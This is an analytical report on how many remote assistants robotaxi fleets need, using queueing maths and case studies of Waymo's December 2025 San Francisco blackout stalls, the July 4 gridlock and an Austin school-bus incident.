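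None of this shows that Waymo's cars needed help less often than Cruise's had. Cruise's cars were in a remote assistance session 2–4% of the time. At 23 driving cars per assistant, the same demand would keep Waymo's staff busy for 45–91% of their shifts. The upper end would leave too little slack for a busy hour, but the lower end is an ordinary workload. Waymo's cars may well have needed much less help than that, but only the request data could show it.

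Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its miles without a passenger. An empty car on its way to a pick-up can meet the same blocked lane as a full one and needs the same help, so Waymo must staff for more requests than riders experience.

### Fleet growth after February

The fleet has grown since Waymo wrote to Markey, but no newer staffing figure has appeared. In September, Jalopnik reported over 3,800 vehicles and repeated February's figure of 70 assistants. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) cites two later recall filings that each cover 4,488 vehicles. Dividing 4,488 by 70 would give 64 vehicles per assistant, but the vehicle count is from autumn and the staff count is from February. If Waymo had kept its February ratio as the fleet grew to 4,488, it would have had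 about 105 assistants on duty.

The number of trips has grown too. Hubbard reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, close to Waymo's weekly total across all its cities in February.

One of the recalls followed several incidents in which cars entered closed freeway lanes, and Waymo has stopped all freeway trips until it is confident that it has solved the problem. The cars now drive only on slower streets, where each mile takes longer and probably produces more requests, so the fleet's average requests per mile could rise for a while even as the software improves.

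*Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. At the February ratio, 20,000 vehicles would need about 470 assistants on duty and nearly 2,000 employed in total. Waymo expects to need fewer. McNamara writes that requests grow more slowly than miles and that staffing will follow the requests.

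## How many assistants a fleet needs

Waymo's remote assistance staff could grow more slowly than its fleet even if its software stopped improving. A larger fleet needs fewer assistants per car because random peaks in demand are smaller relative to average demand. Call centres use the same calculation to plan staffing, and it applies to robotaxis as long as the cars need help independently of one another.

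### Workload and waiting

The calculation starts with the workload, which is the average number of assistants busy at one time:

workload = vehicles on the road × requests per vehicle per hour × handling time in hours

Suppose 1,000 moving vehicles each send one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to handle. That makes 30,000 seconds of work an hour. One assistant can work 3,600 seconds an hour, so the requests would keep 8.33 assistants busy full time. With eight on duty, the backlog would grow every hour. Nine could keep up on average, but about three quarters of the requests would have to wait, because requests don't arrive evenly. A dozen cars may request help in the same half-minute, and assistants can't use earlier idle time to handle those requests.

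Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, calculates the chance of waiting with a formula called Erlang C, which dates from 1917 and which many call centres use. Let a be the workload and m the number of assistants on duty, where m is larger than a. Then:

F = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(m−1)/(m−1)!

Q = (a^m / m!) × m / (m − a)

chance that a request must wait = Q / (F + Q)

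Each term of F is proportional to the share of time that a particular number of requests, from zero to m − 1, is in progress, which leaves at least one assistant free. Q is proportional to the share of time that all assistants are busy. Dividing Q by F + Q gives the share of time with nobody free, which is also the share of requests that arrive when nobody is free.

| Assistants on duty for 1,000 vehicles | Utilisation | Requests that must wait | Average wait for those requests |
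| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 93% | 76% | 45 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 49% | 18 seconds |
| 12 | 69% | 18% | 8 seconds |
| 14 | 60% | 5% | 5 seconds |
| 22 | 38% | under 0.01% | 2 seconds |

The right row depends on the consequences of a wait. Goodall says a typical call-centre target is to answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds, which the example fleet would meet with ten assistants. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) cites a CNBC report that Cruise answered 98% of its sessions within three seconds. The example fleet would need 15 assistants to match that.

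A company can quickly estimate the spare staff it needs by taking a multiple of the workload's square root, with a larger multiple if it wants cars to wait less often. This works because, if there were always enough assistants, the number of requests in progress would vary around the workload with a standard deviation equal to that square root. Here the workload is 8.33 and its square root is 2.9, so a multiple of two adds 5.8 assistants, for a total of about 14.

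Erlang C assumes that requests arrive at random around a steady average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long), and that every car waits until someone answers. The formula overstates waiting times when cars resolve their own requests while waiting, as Waymo's often do. It would understate them if a few cases took half an hour each, because each would occupy an assistant while other requests accumulated.

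### Why large pools are cheaper

A fleet of 100 vehicles with the same request rate and handling time has a workload of 0.83 assistants, so one assistant could keep up but would be busy about 83% of the time. The company needs three assistants to keep the share of requests that have to wait near 5%.

| Vehicles on the road | Workload | Assistants on duty | Requests that must wait | Vehicles per assistant | Utilisation |
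| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.83 | 3 | 5.8% | 33 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 14 | 5.3% | 71 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 100 | 5.0% | 100 | 83% |

Ten separate fleets of 100 vehicles would need 30 assistants in total, while a shared pool would need 14. Cars that have to wait would also wait five seconds in the shared pool instead of 14 seconds. The gain tapers off as the pool grows, because pooling can't raise the ratio above 120 vehicles per assistant, when every assistant is busy all the time.

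Pooling saves more assistants when a company wants almost no waiting, because a stricter target requires more spare staff and pooling reduces that need. For fewer than one request in 10,000 to wait, ten separate fleets of 100 would need seven assistants each, or 70 in all, while the pool would need 22.

In a simulation by Hickert and colleagues, a single team of remote supervisors for Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties also needed fewer people than three separate teams, and its advantage grew as the required reliability rose. The simulation used real traffic data to reconstruct one Wednesday in August 2018 on the counties' motorways, with 1,097 places where vehicles must merge. It assumed that a supervisor would watch each automated vehicle's merge whenever another vehicle could reach the merge point within five seconds.

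Their results also show the danger of staffing for the daily average. When a quarter of the vehicles in Los Angeles County were automated and did not communicate with one another, an average of 8.1 supervisors were busy, close to the workload in the example above, but the peak was 32. A centre with 14 people would have left some merges unsupervised at that peak, and a merging car can't wait in a queue. Even 32 supervisors is far fewer than the 5,067 that the county would have needed at its peak with one person per automated vehicle. That comparison overstates the reduction in staff, however, because the remote supervisors watch only merges, while a person assigned to one vehicle watches everything.

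A company gets the full benefit of pooling only if any assistant can take any request. Waymo certifies its agents by type of request, which could split one large pool into several small ones unless most agents are certified for most types. Separate teams for different countries or languages would also split the pool.

Large pools also have less room for error, because their assistants have less idle time to absorb a surge. If demand rises by 20%, the workload of the 1,000-vehicle fleet goes from 8.3 to 10, and with 14 assistants about 17% of requests wait. The same rise takes the 10,000-vehicle fleet's workload from 83 to 100. All 100 of its assistants are then busy, and the queue keeps growing until demand falls.

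### An estimate for the whole United States

Goodall applied Erlang C to every vehicle in the country. He assumed that all driving was automated and that each vehicle needed a remote operator once every 397 hours, for an average of five minutes. At the busiest hour of the day shift, 25.3 million vehicles would be on the road, creating enough work to occupy about 5,300 operators. At the busiest hour of the night shift, 17.7 million vehicles would occupy about 3,700.

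To set the acceptable chance of a wait, he reasoned that the risk of a car needing help when no assistant is free should be no higher than the risk of a human driver becoming incapacitated. He used medical events among airline pilots as a proxy for driver incapacitation. At one request every 397 hours, this limit allows only about one request in 11,000 to wait.

The two shifts together need 9,536 operators, which Goodall doubled to 19,072 to cover days off. His inputs imply that only about 5,600 of them would be on duty during the day. Spare staff add less than 6% to the number of operators the workload alone requires, whereas a similar standard takes the 1,000-vehicle fleet from 8.33 operators to 22. At national scale, Goodall found that tightening the target from one failure in 100 to one in a billion required only 6.3% more operators.

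The result depends far more on how often cars ask for help. The 397-hour figure comes from Waymo's 2018 disengagement reports to California, which count the times a test driver took over or the technology failed. Goodall used it "in the absence of a better metric" and warned that cars might ask for help more often than test drivers had taken over. Cruise's cars later sent a request every four to five miles, over 2,000 times Waymo's 2018 disengagement rate per mile. If every vehicle asked once an hour and each request took one minute, Goodall's workforce estimate would rise to 1.4 million. At five minutes per request, it would be 7.2 million, more than the 4.4 million people who worked as drivers in the United States.

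So the 19,072 figure is a poor forecast of how many people automated driving would employ. With the same input, Uber's 3.9 million drivers, many of them part-time, would be replaced by 208 full-time remote operators. Each operator would look after far more cars than Waymo's assistants did in 2026, when the company had 43 vehicles per assistant on duty.

### Why remote driving takes more people

Advice usually takes seconds, but a remote driver stays busy until the car has passed the obstacle or finished the trip. Suppose the 1,000 vehicles still ask once an hour, but a person drives each one past its obstacle, which takes five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The workload rises tenfold to 83, and the company needs 100 people on duty instead of 14 to hold the share of requests that wait to about 5%. If people drove the vehicles all the time, then whenever every vehicle was moving, the workload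 would be 1,000 and sharing would save nothing.

Remote drivers can still save labour if the vehicles spend much of the day parked. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (Madadi, Nadi and colleagues, 2023) simulated lorries in the Dutch province of South Holland. Remote drivers did all the driving and could switch to another lorry when one stopped to load or unload. The average tour lasted 7.4 hours, including 3.7 hours of driving, so a perfectly arranged schedule would need about 0.5 drivers per lorry.

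With 0.6 remote drivers per lorry, the simulated tours finished without delay. At 0.5, in the runs that began at midnight, average waits reached four to ten minutes and over 90% of tours finished in the usual time. At 0.3, on a nine-hour shift with three minutes for each takeover, lorries that had to queue waited an average of 85 minutes, and the day's work took 86% longer.

A centre that operated around the clock needed about 0.3 remote drivers per lorry, with average waits of four to 12 minutes, partly because departures were more spread out. That figure must refer to seats, not people, since nobody works a 24-hour shift. Over a nine-hour day, remote driving saved at most about half of the driving labour, so one remote driver would cover roughly two lorries, compared with 71 vehicles per assistant in the advice example.

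Remote driving saves less labour with taxis than with lorries, because taxis spend less time at loading docks. Madadi and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation which found that remotely driven taxis could need up to 27% fewer drivers. Some of the saving comes from drivers no longer having to travel between trips. The University of Minnesota's *Could Remote Drivers Be the Future of Ride Hailing?* explains that today's drivers lose time moving from places with little demand to places with more. A remote driver can finish a trip in a quiet suburb and start the next in a car that is already downtown.

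*Human in the Loop Automation* (Benjaafar, Wang and Yang, 2025) models a taxi service with fewer remote drivers than cars. It distinguishes three regimes, in which the supply of cars is limited, intermediate or rich relative to the workload, so the ratio of drivers to cars also depends on how many cars the company can afford to leave idle. In all three regimes, a 30-minute ride requires at least 30 minutes of driver time.

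Assistants who advise vehicles rather than drive them may also be able to handle several requests at once. The calculations above assume that each person handles one at a time. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) likewise gives each remote operator one vehicle at a time, which is hard to avoid when the operator uses a steering wheel. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways of controlling automated vehicles remotely at road works and found that operators could handle several requests in parallel, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one. If assistants could handle two requests at once without slowing down, the workload would halve, but a test at simulated road works is weak evidence for staffing a night shift on that assumption.

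### When requests arrive in batches

Requests can reasonably be treated as independent when their causes are unrelated, such as a cardboard box on one street and a double-parked van on another, but not when one cause affects many cars. Suppose the 1,000 requests an hour arrive in 100 groups of ten because ten cars at a time reach the same closed street. The average number of requests in progress is still 8.33, but the standard deviation rises from 2.9 to 6.8. Covering the average plus two standard deviations then takes about 22 assistants instead of 14.

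*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) works out the mathematics for batches, although its batches have a different cause. In the system it studies, a car that expects trouble sends its current state to a remote centre. Software simulates many ways the scene could develop, and a different person answers each version before the car reaches the difficult spot. Several people can also answer the same version as a check. One request therefore creates a batch of perhaps hundreds of jobs, and larger batches prepare the car better.

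They calculated how many operators a fleet would need for the probability of demand reaching or exceeding capacity to be only 0.001. In their first calculation, each taxi drives 70,000 miles a year and disengages once every 5,205 miles, which was Cruise's rate in 2018. Each job takes one minute, and jobs come in batches of around 100, 250 or 500. In a fleet of 1,000 taxis, even batches of 500 require no more than one operator per taxi.

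This standard is easy to meet because there is so little work. On those inputs, 1,000 taxis send about two requests an hour. If each request is a batch of 500 one-minute jobs, the average workload is only about 16 operators, but each batch needs 500 people at the same moment. Almost all of them would be idle almost all the time unless they had other work they could drop instantly.

The number of operators needed grows in proportion to the size of the batches, but more slowly than the number of batches. Daw and colleagues compare cities by assuming that all vehicles are automated and disengage at Waymo's 2018 rate. Los Angeles has 2.1 times as much driving as Minneapolis but would need only 1.8 times as many operators. For New York's 9.3 million vehicles, they calculate 27.1 operators per job in a batch, or 2,710 operators for batches of 100 and 13,550 for batches of 500.

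The city figures look too low for the target of 0.001. At the paper's utilisation of 87.3% for New York, 23.7 of the 27.1 would be busy on average, leaving 3.4 spare. The paper's normal approximation implies a standard deviation of 3.4, so an ordinary fluctuation would use up all the spare capacity. By that approximation, New York would need a ratio of about 34, or 3,400 operators for batches of 100. This doesn't affect the finding about batch size, which follows from the variance.

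### When every car keeps asking

A batch ends when the assistants have answered it. In a larger disruption, such as the San Francisco power failure of December 2025, the cause remains after a request is answered, and a car may need help again a few streets later. Suppose all 1,000 vehicles ask for help after every five minutes of driving, and 14 assistants are on duty. At 30 seconds per request, they can clear 1,680 requests an hour, so each vehicle gets an answer about once every 36 minutes. In that time it spends five minutes driving, half a minute being helped and about 30 minutes waiting.

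At any moment, about 140 vehicles would be moving and nearly 850 would be waiting for an assistant. If they waited in traffic lanes, they would delay other traffic too. Even with twice as many assistants, each vehicle would wait 12 minutes. Although 14 assistants had been comfortable an hour earlier, the company would now need at least 91 on duty to keep up, plus some to spare.

Koopman argues that companies need surge capacity for this reason, and points out that a more cautious rule for requesting help makes the possible surge larger. A company that has its cars request help more readily, to make them safer in normal operation, should therefore also plan for more staff during a surge. Many of the incidents reviewed in *When Stopping Fails* (2026) also took emergency crews' time away from more urgent work, because the crews had to get remote help for a car or disable its automation by hand.

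Goodall tested a milder emergency in 2020. He added a million vehicles to national traffic at the busiest hour, as if people were fleeing an attack, but kept the request rate at one per 397 hours. On the night shift, 57% of requests had to wait. The average wait was eight seconds across all requests, which works out to about 14 seconds for those that queued. Waits stayed short mainly because the extra vehicles added less than 6% to the night's traffic and didn't need help more often than usual.

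Goodall considered a much worse case in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024). Authorities close a city's roads during a manhunt, for example by changing digital maps, and the cars' software will no longer drive. He estimates that 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at an average moment. If they all needed a remote driver, they would outnumber his figure of 19,072 operators for the entire country by almost eight to one.

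Even that comparison is too favorable, because the 19,072 include everyone who is off duty. The roughly 5,600 assistants on the day shift would have 26 Boston vehicles each. At five minutes per vehicle, the last vehicle in each queue would wait over two hours. This assumes that five minutes is enough to get each car somewhere useful and that no vehicles elsewhere in the country need help in the meantime.

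No company will keep that many people in reserve, so it has to limit demand or decide which cars wait. *Vehicle Routing Problems in the Age of Semi-Autonomous Driving* (2025) plans routes so that the number of remote controllers in use never exceeds a fixed limit. This works for stretches of road where the need for help is predictable, but a sudden blackout would disrupt the plan. *FleetAgent* (2026) uses compact messages from the cars to try to identify which ones are likely to need an operator's attention. Ranking cars this way could put one blocking a fire station ahead of one parked at the kerb, but the assistants would still clear only 1,680 requests an hour.

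Making each answer last longer would help more. If an assistant could tell a car how to treat every dark traffic light on its route, instead of one junction at a time, the car might drive for 30 minutes before needing help again. With the same 14 assistants, the wait would fall from 30 minutes to about five.

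## The San Francisco power failure of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo robotaxis drove in the affected area. They could cross a junction with dead lights on their own, but sometimes sent a remote assistant a confirmation request first. By early evening there were so many requests that assistants responded late, and cars stood waiting at junctions. The outage has the fullest public record so far of any case of correlated demand in a working fleet.

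### From the first dark signals to Sunday evening

The first traffic signals went dark at noon, according to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) (Waymo, 2026). The utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, said the significant outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later, with some 130,000 customers affected, according to Smart Cities Dive. Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic to make room for other crews, according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

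At about 3 pm Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power, but it kept taking passengers. Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble at dark traffic signals during these hours. At about 5 pm, around sunset, requests rose far above normal. In *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, Mijares Torres (2025) interviewed a passenger whose car had driven normally through quieter streets but stopped a minute from his destination, at a busy junction where people were crossing in front of it. He tried customer support for about three minutes, then gave up and walked home.

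An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm encountered a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. At a fire in Chinatown, another car blocked Grant Avenue and delayed firefighters. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about that car at 5:46 pm, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its service nine minutes later.

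The suspension didn't clear the streets. Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. A car returning to a depot still has to cross any junctions on its route where the traffic lights are out. The city received the most reports of stuck cars between 6 and 8 pm. Depots can also jam, and *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) relays a depot worker's description of cars arriving and leaving at once, each waiting for the others to move.

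At 8:24 pm, Mawakana texted Lurie that all locations were clear. Service resumed on Sunday evening, except in places that still had no power (Nusca, 2025, *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout*).

### How a cheap precaution became a bottleneck

Waymo introduced the confirmation check early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars on the road. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the outage, Waymo said the approach had worked in smaller outages. The check delays a single car by a few seconds while an assistant looks at the junction and agrees that the car may go. It provides some protection against a car entering a junction when it shouldn't.

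Waymo's cars normally keep driving while they wait for help, but according to Waymo's filing, they stay stopped at a dark signal until an assistant responds. A late response therefore left a car standing in the lane with traffic behind it. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a system that pauses in live traffic where a human driver would not is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4.

Smith, a law professor, also noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. An assistant may then have to free one car before advice can help the next, which is hard if the company's software treats every request separately. He suspected that robotaxi companies are bad at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many for the available staff, and that this can make delays compound. He was speculating, but some arithmetic suggests that the number of dark signals doesn't fully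 explain the delays.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If every crossing had needed one 30-second confirmation, the work would have totaled about 58 hours, which the 70 assistants Waymo reported in February could have finished in 50 minutes. Even if a third of the crossings fell within a single hour, they would have kept an average of 19 assistants busy, a modest load even though Waymo's staff also covered other cities.

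So either the requests took much longer than 30 seconds, or cars sent several requests from the same junction, or far fewer than 70 people were free to answer. At two minutes per request, the same busy hour would have occupied 78 assistants, more than Waymo had on duty worldwide. Two minutes doesn't seem long for a gridlocked junction full of pedestrians, where the gap an assistant approved may close before the car moves.

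The timing also suggests that the junctions had become harder for the cars to handle. The outage peaked at about 3 pm, but requests did not surge until two hours later. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told a city hearing that the scale of the blackout and the cars' caution at dark signals had combined as the outage continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Darkness and worsening traffic may have made the cars less certain, and each car that stopped made the traffic worse for the next. Waymo has not published the request counts and response times needed to test this.

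### The part played by mobile networks

*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that experts at first suspected the blackout had knocked out mobile service and cut the cars off from their assistants. Waymo partly confirmed this when a spokesperson said that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, 2025).

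Waymo's blog post the next day attributed the delays to the volume of requests and did not mention connectivity. Neither did its January filing, which gave the same explanation, although the CPUC had asked specifically for the causes. Poor connections probably slowed some answers, but a shortage of available staff looks like the larger problem, because city dispatchers who got through to Waymo's hotline for first responders were also left on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests. Waymo counts the team that talks to police among its 70 assistants, so the cars and the emergency services may have needed some of the same people at once.

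### Counting the stalled cars

Waymo initially refused to say how many cars had stopped. At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Judge Robert Mason asked whether the number alone was confidential. Waymo's lawyer said it was, because anyone who compared it with a map of the traffic signals that had lost power could learn how heavily the company uses its fleet. Three weeks later Waymo released the figure voluntarily. CPUC's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026) and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) both report the exchange between Mason and the lawyer.

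Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, nearly two per car. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which there were at least 63 according to SFCTA. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this confuses the number of stops with the number of cars.

The total of 1,593 stops is at best a rough guide to the backlog. The CPUC's definition covers stops in which a car can't proceed without outside help, but Waymo says its count may include ordinary waits in traffic, and that only expert review of each stop could show whether help was necessary. The count excludes stops of less than two minutes, so the stops it includes lasted at least 53 hours in total. They may have lasted several times that, but Waymo has declined to say how long its cars obstructed traffic.

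The city counted 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, against six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked buses or other vehicles of Muni, the city's public transport service, and one Muni vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. First responders recorded moving at least four robotaxis themselves, while Waymo knew of two. SFMTA thinks its own figures are too low because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. It also concedes that it can't easily separate the harm done by the cars from that done by the blackout. Calls to 911 rose by about 40% that day, and most were unrelated to robotaxis.

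No other driverless fleet offers a good comparison. Elon Musk posted that Tesla's robotaxis were unaffected, but Tesla's cars in San Francisco had human drivers, as its representative told the CPUC. Zoox had no answer ready when Mason asked about its vehicles.

### The city's complaints and Waymo's reply

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on for 53 minutes. Waymo called the December outage a "novel challenge", which is fair for the number of dark signals, but SFMTA describes a similar failure to get help by phone on 8 June 2025. Five calls lasting 38 minutes in total produced no effective response that day, and the mayor had to send a text.

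At the hearing on 2 March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's head of emergency management, said her colleagues had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, accepted full responsibility for the gaps in communication. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, he admitted the company had not performed well and said it now keeps a line open to the city during large events.

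Cooper also defended the late suspension, saying that Waymo didn't immediately cancel trips and pause the service because it tries to get riders to their destinations. This is a good reason to finish trips already under way, but it doesn't explain why Waymo kept accepting new ones until 5:55 pm, almost three hours after its own buildings had lost power. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

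William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and blamed the human check for the jams. He told the San Francisco Chronicle that they could have cleared if the cars had been free to proceed without the check. Waymo has since moved partly towards his view.

### Fewer questions or more staff

Waymo's main fix is to reduce how often its cars request remote assistance. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars in that region take this into account when they reach a dark signal. Jain said at the hearing that they "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also triggers an alert, so that staff can act sooner than they did in December.

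When a single car detects no light at a junction, there is limited evidence about whether the signal is dead or the car has failed to detect it. If the whole district has no power, a dead signal is much more likely. Staff at the operations centre can then settle the question for hundreds of cars with one decision.

Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to hire more people and be able to expand its workforce much further in an emergency. Mark Gruberg, of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance, had told the CPUC that no company could plausibly keep enough remote operators for such emergencies. Gruberg's argument is stronger on cost. The 78 extra assistants in the busy hour above would more than double Waymo's staff on duty. Keeping them on duty around the clock would cost about $20 million a year at the $30 an hour assumed earlier for Cruise, though less if many worked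 in the Philippines.

Staff on call would be cheaper, but they would need the same certification as other staff, and in December only 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension. The number of staff required would also grow in proportion to the number of cars in the blackout, since sharing staff among cars saves little when all the cars need help at once.

However, when cars ask for confirmation less often, assistants have fewer chances to catch mistakes. Waymo hasn't said how often assistants told a car at a dark signal to stay where it was. If they nearly always agreed with the car, little safety has been lost, but if they often disagreed, Waymo's cars now make some crossings that a person would have prevented.

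The fix also covers only one kind of emergency. After an earthquake, cars would meet rubble, burst water mains and closed streets. Information about a power failure would be of little help with these, so the case for reserve staff is stronger there. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, wants regulators to ensure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. SFMTA asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and that companies test in exercises with city agencies. Waymo wouldn't tell the supervisors in March when it would have more capacity to respond.

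### The Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks, and Waymo's cars stalled again. The traffic lights were working, so the night did not test the blackout fix. According to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*, several robotaxis stopped in traffic lanes and some ran out of battery. Tow trucks got caught in the same traffic, and some removals took three to four hours.

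*Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) puts the number of cars at about a dozen, while The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports dozens. KQED counts more than 30 in the event's only parking area, where they blocked spaces for hours. Some counts may include only cars that broke down, while others may include every car caught in the jam.

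No public evidence shows that remote assistance was a bottleneck that night. News accounts describe crowds, unexpected road closures, flat batteries and late tow trucks, which are enough to explain the longest delays. A remote assistant can't free a car boxed in by traffic or recharge its battery. Slow answers may still have delayed some cars earlier in the evening, and only Waymo's request logs could rule that out. But in the reported cases, too few tow trucks could reach the cars. A larger battery reserve or an earlier order to leave the area would probably have helped more than another 70 assistants.

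The robotaxis were also not the only cause of the gridlock. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) points to the large number of private cars. The letter blaming Waymo for key obstructions came from Uber, which competes with it for passengers in San Francisco.

Lurie, until then one of Waymo's main political allies, wrote to California's transportation secretary in July to ask for tougher rules. He wants companies to keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes, change routes and service in real time during emergencies, share live data with the city, and prove in tests that their cars can cope with large public events. These demands concern results, so a company could meet them with better software, more staff or fewer cars on the road. That flexibility suits the two events because their causes were so different. A minimum number of assistants might have shortened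 the queue in December but would have done little in July. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that on 28 July Lurie also backed a proposal in Congress that focuses on how driverless cars behave around first responders.

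## Wrong advice and the Austin school bus

On 12 January 2026, about three weeks after remote assistants answered too late during the San Francisco blackout, an assistant gave a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, the wrong answer. The car had stopped for a school bus and sent a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. There was no crash. The main source is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them.

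### Six vehicles on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 am, the westbound bus had stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side, were out. East Oltorf Street has two through-lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane for eastbound traffic and no divider, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road.

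The Waymo car, a Jaguar with nobody inside, was heading east toward the bus in the left through-lane and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a request with the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the answer came, another car passed in the lane to the Waymo car's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus, and so did a car behind it, bringing the number of vehicles that had passed the bus to six.

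Until the remote assistant replied, the ADS had responded to the school bus more correctly than at least four nearby drivers. Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests for help themselves, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether this one would have kept waiting without an answer.

Waymo's cars had passed school buses before, but for a different reason. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a news report about a car that came out of a side street and turned across the front of a bus, near pupils getting off. Waymo explained a related fault that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release in August had changed how the ADS predicted what other road users would do. While a car waited for a school bus, the ADS could wrongly identify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way.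 Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

That fault doesn't fit the January sequence well. The Austin car moved off after receiving an answer, eight weeks after Waymo had finished the update. NHTSA had already asked Waymo about remote assistance in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December. The agency wanted to know what part assistants played at stopped school buses, and how they or the ADS decided that a car could proceed. It also requested video of any remote assistance in the incidents and an explanation of how Waymo changes the assistants' interface.

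### What a car can reject

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The case does give reason to doubt the broader assurances, such as Zoox's statement that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Zoox can guarantee this only when the robotaxi correctly detects what is around it. Waymo's assurance was narrower and did not cover the answer "No" given in Austin, because McNamara wrote in Waymo's letter only that the ADS was designed to refuse unsafe "path suggestions".

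The ADS can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect, but the sensors are much less useful for checking an answer about what something means or what the law requires. In Austin, the car had sent remote assistance a question about the school bus's signals. The road ahead could be clear whether or not the car was allowed to proceed, so an empty lane was not evidence that the reply was wrong.

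Waymo's recall filing is another example of the same gap. The company pointed out that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people had stayed fully functional while its cars drove past stopped buses. That reduces the danger, but the law makes drivers wait partly because a child may run out from in front of the bus, where neither a driver nor a sensor could see the child.

A short calculation shows why a car would normally accept the assistant's word. Let p be the ADS's estimate, before it asks, of the probability that the signals are active. Let r be the share of such questions that assistants answer correctly, whichever answer is right. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active becomes:

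p × (1 − r) ÷ [p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × r]

| ADS's estimate before asking | After "No", if assistants are right 90% of the time | After "No", if assistants are right 99% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 80% | 31% | 4% |
| 95% | 68% | 16% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% |

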